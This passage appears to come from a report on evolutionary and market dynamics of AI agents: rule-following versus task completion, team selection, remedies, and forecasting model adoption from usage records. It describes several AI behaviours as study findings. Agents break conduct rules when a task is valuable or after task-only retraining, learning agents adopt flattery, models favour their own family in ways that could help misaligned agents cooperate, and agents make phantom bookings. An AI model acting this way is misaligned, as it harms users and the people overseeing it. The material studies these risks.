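An agent can also learn from experience when to put a rule ahead of its task. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, such as sending a document or withholding it. In each generation, one of the two actions earns a reward, and only agents that took that action leave copies, as in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

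A lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies taking each action matches how often that action is rewarded. If completing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, the fastest-growing lineage sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

This result requires all copies to face the same judgment at the same time. If each customer judged their own agent independently, the agent that always completed the task would keep 80% of its customers, compared with 68% for its rival, and would win. When all copies face the same judgment in half of the generations, the best share for the task is 88%. Selection therefore does little to protect a rule that customers enforce one at a time and only occasionally, while a scandal that affects every copy of an agent protects the rule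 better.

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to set an agent's conduct in advance or let it develop:

- An agent that cares only about its task does best in a test environment that rewards nothing else. Among people, its lineage ends with the first generation that rewards conduct.
- An agent with fixed weights for task and conduct survives, but a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. It will share a document that people never want shared once the request is urgent enough.
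- A learning agent counts how often people rewarded each action in each kind of situation. After n experiences, k of which rewarded the task, it completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n).

The learning agent ends up close to people's judgments. After 20,000 generations in a simulated environment, it lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best agent with fixed weights. A larger task reward doesn't move it away from those judgments, because it counts only how often people reward an action.

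However, an agent can lose what it learned from people. Suppose people withheld their reward for completing the task all 100 times in some situation, and a developer then trains the agent further in an environment that scores only task completion. The agent needs another 100 experiences before it breaks the rule half the time, but after only 12 it is more likely than not to have broken it at least once. If it had 1,000 earlier experiences, it needs another 1,000 to break the rule half the time, but only 37 before a first violation is more likely than not. More training among people therefore delays the first violation much less than it delays the point where the agent breaks the rule half the time. If a developer deploys 100 copies of the agent with 1,000 earlier experiences, at least one copy will probably break the rule after about four new experiences each. An agent that gives each new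 experience a weight of 10% breaks the rule half the time within seven, however long it spent among people.

A developer can build in a prohibition that no experience can undo, but the rule may be wrong. If people want the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition lasts 20 encounters on average. A strong initial bias is a compromise, but not always a good one. Brennan and colleagues give one agent a bias equal to 10,000 earlier experiences and run 100 copies of it through 139 encounters. If the rule is right and a single violation would end the deployment, the agent has a 25% chance of surviving. If the rule is wrong, its chance is 0.1%, no better than with the prohibition, while an agent without the bias has a 92% chance. Prohibitions therefore suit rules that people are sure of and where one violation would be disastrous.

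In experiments with small neural networks, the training method mattered as much as the environment. A network that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept training on its whole history, came close to people's judgments. Networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions did not, because they moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. These experiments don't establish that language models behave the same way. The learning agent also adopts whatever its environment rewards, including flattery if users reward it.

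### Selection between groups

Aligned agents can also get back the benefits they provide when they mostly share them with each other. In the public goods game, where the group shares the doubled contributions, an agent in a group of four gets back only half of what it gives and needs the rest from its groupmates. Contributors earn more than selfish agents only if their groupmates are at least 33 percentage points more likely to contribute than selfish agents' groupmates are. In groups of 64, the gap has to be at least 49 points.

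Selecting whole teams is one way to produce such a gap. Suppose a company runs two teams of four agents, and the agents differ only in their prompts. The first team has three agents with collective prompts, who each contribute one unit, and one agent with a selfish prompt. The second has one collective agent and three selfish ones.

| | Team with three collective agents | Team with one collective agent |
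|---|---|---|
| Each collective agent gains | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each selfish agent gains | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole team gains | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The selfish agents do better inside both teams, so a company that copies the prompt of its best individual agent will spread selfishness. If it instead replaces the whole weaker team with a copy of the stronger one, the share of collective agents rises from 50% to 75%. The teams are then identical, so the company has to keep introducing variation to have different teams to choose between. It also has to avoid promoting the best earner within a team, because that would undo the gain.

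Small groups can have a similar effect even if nobody selects whole teams, which is probably why collective strategies remained common in some of the four-agent games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

Team selection also fails if agents move freely between teams, as it did in the model of creative work when people's groups had open boundaries. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested whether agents would move, using eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. Members didn't leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving was free. Many agents running on weaker models did move when the richer group invited them, so a company would have to control recruitment as well. The team label itself may make agents more cooperative. In *When groups attract* (2026), models from six families were, on average, more likely to contribute to a public good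 when their prompt gave them an identity that took the group into account than when it gave them an individual-oriented one.

Agents may also favour copies of themselves without help from a company. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for instances of their own model family than for others. This returns benefits to a type whether or not it serves its users well. Cassel et al. warn that such consideration could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other.

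### What each remedy requires

Agents can protect cooperation by punishing those who exploit them. In the two-player games with messages, partners punished deceptive agents by no longer cooperating with them, which kept deceptive agents from spreading. Punishment is less dependable when the punisher must give up some of its own payoff. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), such punishment raises contributions in human groups but lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

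*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts can't distinguish every relevant future situation, no common set of incentives can remove all loss of welfare. The paper argues for prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others. They could do the right thing in situations that contracts don't cover, but they still have to survive in a market where doing so lowers their own payoff.

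| Remedy | What it requires | Who would have to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for aligned agents | A test that separates the types by more than cost divided by bonus | Buyers, or a certifier they share |
| Restoring helpful systems first after a failure | Accurate judgment, and AI that still needs human help | Cloud companies and other operators |
| Penalties | Few errors, and a penalty that is neither too light nor too heavy | Regulators and platforms |
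| Conduct learned from people's rewards | Continued experience among people, and a memory that keeps it | Developers and users |
| Built-in prohibitions | Confidence that the rule is right | Developers |
| Selection of whole teams | Small, separate teams that differ from each other | Companies that run many agents |
| Prosocial training | Protection from cheaper rivals | All developers together, or a regulator |

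Whoever pays for a remedy often gets only a small part of the benefit. A buyer who spends $1,000 testing an agent, for example, improves the market for everyone. If 1,000 buyers share one certifier, the same test costs each of them $1. But any mistake the certifier makes affects all of them, and developers can tailor their agents to a single test.

If prosocial training adds 5 to the cost of each job and buyers can't tell which agents have had it, developers that provide it lose customers to those that don't. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, provided the regulator can tell which developers follow it.

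## Checking a prediction against actual adoption

An invasion forecast can be right about which agent grows but wrong about whether the older one survives or how long the change takes. Usage records from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check, at least for models that software developers pay for by the token.

The most useful public series comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used its web pages to build a daily record of each model's use, complete from January 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and nearly half of recent use was for programming, so the record is of little help in studying people who use chatbots. The research group Epoch AI has released a public explorer of ChatGPT use (announced by Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), but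 it would help only if it separates one model version from the next.

### The Claude Sonnet succession

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 at nearly the same price as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnets took demand mainly from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. They also found that new models on OpenRouter tend to gain use quickly and then level off within weeks.

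*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of Sonnet 4's May 2025 users were still active on it five months later, while later groups of users left faster. If the May group shrank at a constant rate, it lost about 17% of its remaining members each month. But a user who had moved most work elsewhere and came back once would still count as active, so the 40% isn't a share of use.

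Anthropic then withdrew the model on 15 June 2026, with 62 days' notice. Kim (*When the Model Retires*, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models. For Sonnet 4, 79% of the changes came after the shutdown, though not all of these projects had been relying on the model until then. Across all the retired models, reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure.

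The withdrawal makes it impossible to know whether Sonnet 4 would have kept a small, stable share. Open-weight models are better for checking this, because any company can keep hosting an old version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured requests for such models on the platform AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025. Among the most used model families, the older DeepSeek-V3/R1 had 32% of requests and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 had 25%, but the newer version may still have been growing. Li and colleagues say that proving inertia would require usage data aligned with release dates, or records of when each customer moved.

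### Hidden payoffs and switching costs

An invasion test assumes that users respond to any advantage. If they can't see the advantage, or have to pay to switch, adoption will be slower than forecast, and the predicted displacement may never happen.

In *Project Deal*, the stronger agent was worth about $2.57 more per deal. Suppose switching to it takes $200 worth of work. The switch then pays off only after 78 deals, so a user who expects to make 50 will stay with the old agent, however common the new one becomes. A first-time user has nothing to move and picks the new agent. The old agent then declines only as its users leave the market. An analyst should therefore track new and existing users separately, and subtract the switching cost from the new agent's advantage only for existing users.

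The work needed to replace a model varies widely. Kim found that replacing a retired model took a median of 6 added lines of code in applications that only sent prompts and 693 in those that had trained a custom version of the model. Few developers seem to have measured what they gained or lost, since only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned a test suite.

Users' choices can also give an estimate of β, the selection strength. In *Project Deal*, 17 of 28 participants preferred the stronger agent's results. If people switched at that rate, the pairwise imitation formula would give βΔ = ln(17/11) = 0.44, or a β of about 0.17 per dollar of advantage. The stronger agent would then need about 21 rounds of comparisons to grow from 1% to 50% of users. If everyone who compared the two agents chose the stronger one, it would need fewer than five. With only 28 participants, the 95%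 range for β runs from about −0.12 to 0.46, so the survey doesn't show whether the stronger agent would spread.

A β measured for one kind of choice may not apply to another. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and found that a 10% price cut raised a host's use by slightly more than 10%. The first figure partly reflects quality, because better models tend to cost more. Even so, the two results are consistent if customers treat hosts of the same model as interchangeable but don't treat different models that way.

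### Retirements and default settings

Retiring a model can end its coexistence with a newer one even when the payoffs would have kept both in use, and it moves users to the successor whether or not it is better. Of the replacements in Kim's study that named a new model, only 8% moved to another provider, and that share was about the same whether or not the application had broken. Another 16% added a second provider, and most of the rest stayed with their old provider.

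Suppose agent A has 60% of a market and its rival B has 40%. A's developer replaces it with A2, and 8% of A's users leave for B. A2 starts with about 55% of the market, so its invasion fitness when rare is irrelevant.

The timing of a retirement can also distort the measured growth rate. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made replacements at 25 times the earlier weekly rate. Fitting a growth rate to that week would suggest a huge payoff advantage that didn't exist. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, only about 13% of replacements came after the shutdown. Analysts can avoid this distortion by ending the series when the developer announces the retirement and starting a new forecast from the shares after the handover.

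For an agent that can't spread when rare, default settings cause the opposite error, a forecast that is too pessimistic. The agent with the richer offer format, for example, loses below a 25% share and wins above it. A phone company might make it the default for 40% of the market. If 30% of those users change the setting back, the agent keeps 28% of the market and takes over. If 40% change it back, it keeps 24% and dies out. The forecast therefore depends on whether more than 37.5% of those users reject the default, which a company could measure in a small trial.

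A default can also make a viable agent look like a failure. The hard bargainer settles at 25%, so if a default gives it 40%, its share will fall at first. In both cases, the analyst should calculate the advantage g(x) at the share the agent will have after the change.

### Payoffs that change before the market settles

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

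Markets can take longer than that to settle. If the ratio of an entrant's users to all other users grows by about 10% a week, the entrant needs 69 weeks to go from 0.1% of users to half. If the price of the same performance fell 13-fold a year, it would fall about 30-fold over those 69 weeks.

The prices in a payoff table may stay correct even when the table is out of date. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that the posted prices of individual models barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in only 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models. Costs probably fall mostly because cheaper models arrive, so a table goes out of date because it lacks the new types.

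For example, suppose a solved coding task is worth $15 to a user. The established agent solves half of its tasks and charges $1 per attempt, so the user gains an average of $6.50 per attempt. A stronger agent solves 60% but charges $3, so the user gains only $6.00 and the agent can't invade. A newcomer that also solves 60% could invade if it charged less than $2.50. If the price of that success rate falls 13-fold a year, it will drop from $3 to $2.50 in about 26 days.

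The exact rate at which costs fall matters little here. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a level of performance and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, the newcomer would arrive in 15 or 43 days. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold for two mathematics benchmarks, and even at the slower rate the newcomer would arrive within two months. A forecast that the established agent is safe therefore needs an expiry date, which the analyst can estimate by adding a hypothetical type that matches the best agent's performance at a lower price.

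The established agents can change too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine AI systems that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively an agent exploits other people's habits, the faster those habits change. Their argument is theoretical, but even a small response could reverse an invasion forecast. The hard bargainer earns $11 from old agents because they give way. If the old agents' developers taught them to refuse one in ten of its deals, the hard bargainer would average $9.90, and its invasion fitness would drop from +$1 to −$0.10.

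Tests before launch tend to overrate agents that exploit others. A fairer test would measure payoffs only after the developers of existing agents have had a chance to revise them against the new agent.

### Agents that don't meet at random

Agents that deal mostly with others doing the same kind of work may meet their own type more often than its market share suggests. On OpenRouter, people use Anthropic's models mostly for programming and technology, and DeepSeek's mainly for roleplay and casual conversation.

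Let r be the difference between an entrant's chance of meeting another entrant and a resident's chance of meeting one. A rare entrant then meets its own kind with probability r, and its invasion fitness becomes

s(E) + r [π(E,E) − π(E,R)]

The first test then also depends on the entrant's self-play score. The agent with the richer offer format has a fitness of −1 + 3r, so it can spread from a few users if r is above 33%. The hard bargainer has a fitness of 1 − 5r, so it fails if r is above 20%. Assuming random meetings therefore underrates agents that do well with their own kind and overrates those that do badly. Analysts can measure r from records of which agents dealt with each other, or run a separate forecast for each part of the market.

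### Running a back-test

A back-test applies the method to a past date and compares the forecast with what happened next:

1. Choose a date before the outcome was known, and list the types on sale then.
2. Build the payoff table from information available on that date, with error bars.
3. Estimate β from an earlier succession.
4. Write down which type should grow, which of the four results should follow, and the range of shares expected on a later date.
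5. Stop the test if a developer announces a retirement or changes a default.
6. Compare the errors with those of simple rules, such as "the newest model wins", "the cheapest model wins" and "nothing changes".

No published study appears to have checked an invasion prediction against the actual adoption of deployed agents. A single case, such as the succession from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, can prove little. If an analyst in May 2025 had used benchmark scores as payoffs and found that Sonnet 4 scored higher at the same price, both invasion tests would have predicted displacement. The direction would have been right, but the rule "the newest model wins" gives the same prediction without a payoff table. The predicted end state can't be scored, because Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late October 2025.

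The simple rules fail in other cases. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. So the cheapest model doesn't always win, and benchmark scores must leave out something customers value. The rule that the newest model wins does better, since the ten leading models of December 2025 had all appeared within the previous ten months. But it would have predicted that DeepSeek-V3.2 would replace V3/R1, which hadn't happened by the end of 2025. It also misses cases such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which grew without immediately taking usage from other models.

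Only successions in which the invasion forecast and the simple rule disagree can show which is better. If they disagree in eight, the invasion forecast should be right in at least seven to count as better, because coin tosses would do that well only 3.5% of the time.

A back-test also has to look beyond early growth. Suppose an entrant rises from 2% to 8% of users in four weeks. If its odds kept growing at that rate, it would reach 61% eight weeks later. If it instead stops at 15%, the two types may have reached a balance, or switching costs may be keeping the remaining users from adopting it. The analyst can tell which by measuring payoffs again at the new mix. If the entrant still earns more, something the payoff table leaves out, such as switching costs, is limiting adoption.

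### What to report with a forecast

A forecast should state who the users are, how they switch, where the payoffs come from and how uncertain those payoffs are. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* is a good example. The paper gives its copying rule and selection strength, and explains why each agent plays four games per generation. With fewer games, payoffs depend more on luck, which can change which strategies spread.

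A forecast should also list the changes that would reverse it. The table lists them for the agent with the richer offer format, which earns $1 less per deal than the residents when it is rare.

| Assumption behind "it will die out" | What would reverse the forecast |
|---|---|
| It starts with a few users | A default or a large customer gives it more than 25% of the market |
| The old agent stays on sale | A retirement moves more than 25% of the market to it |
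| Agents meet at random | r is above 33% |
| Both agents cost the same | It becomes more than $1 a deal cheaper |
| The measured payoffs are accurate | The $1 disadvantage is within the margin of error |
| Switching is free | Nothing, although a high cost could keep its early users from leaving |
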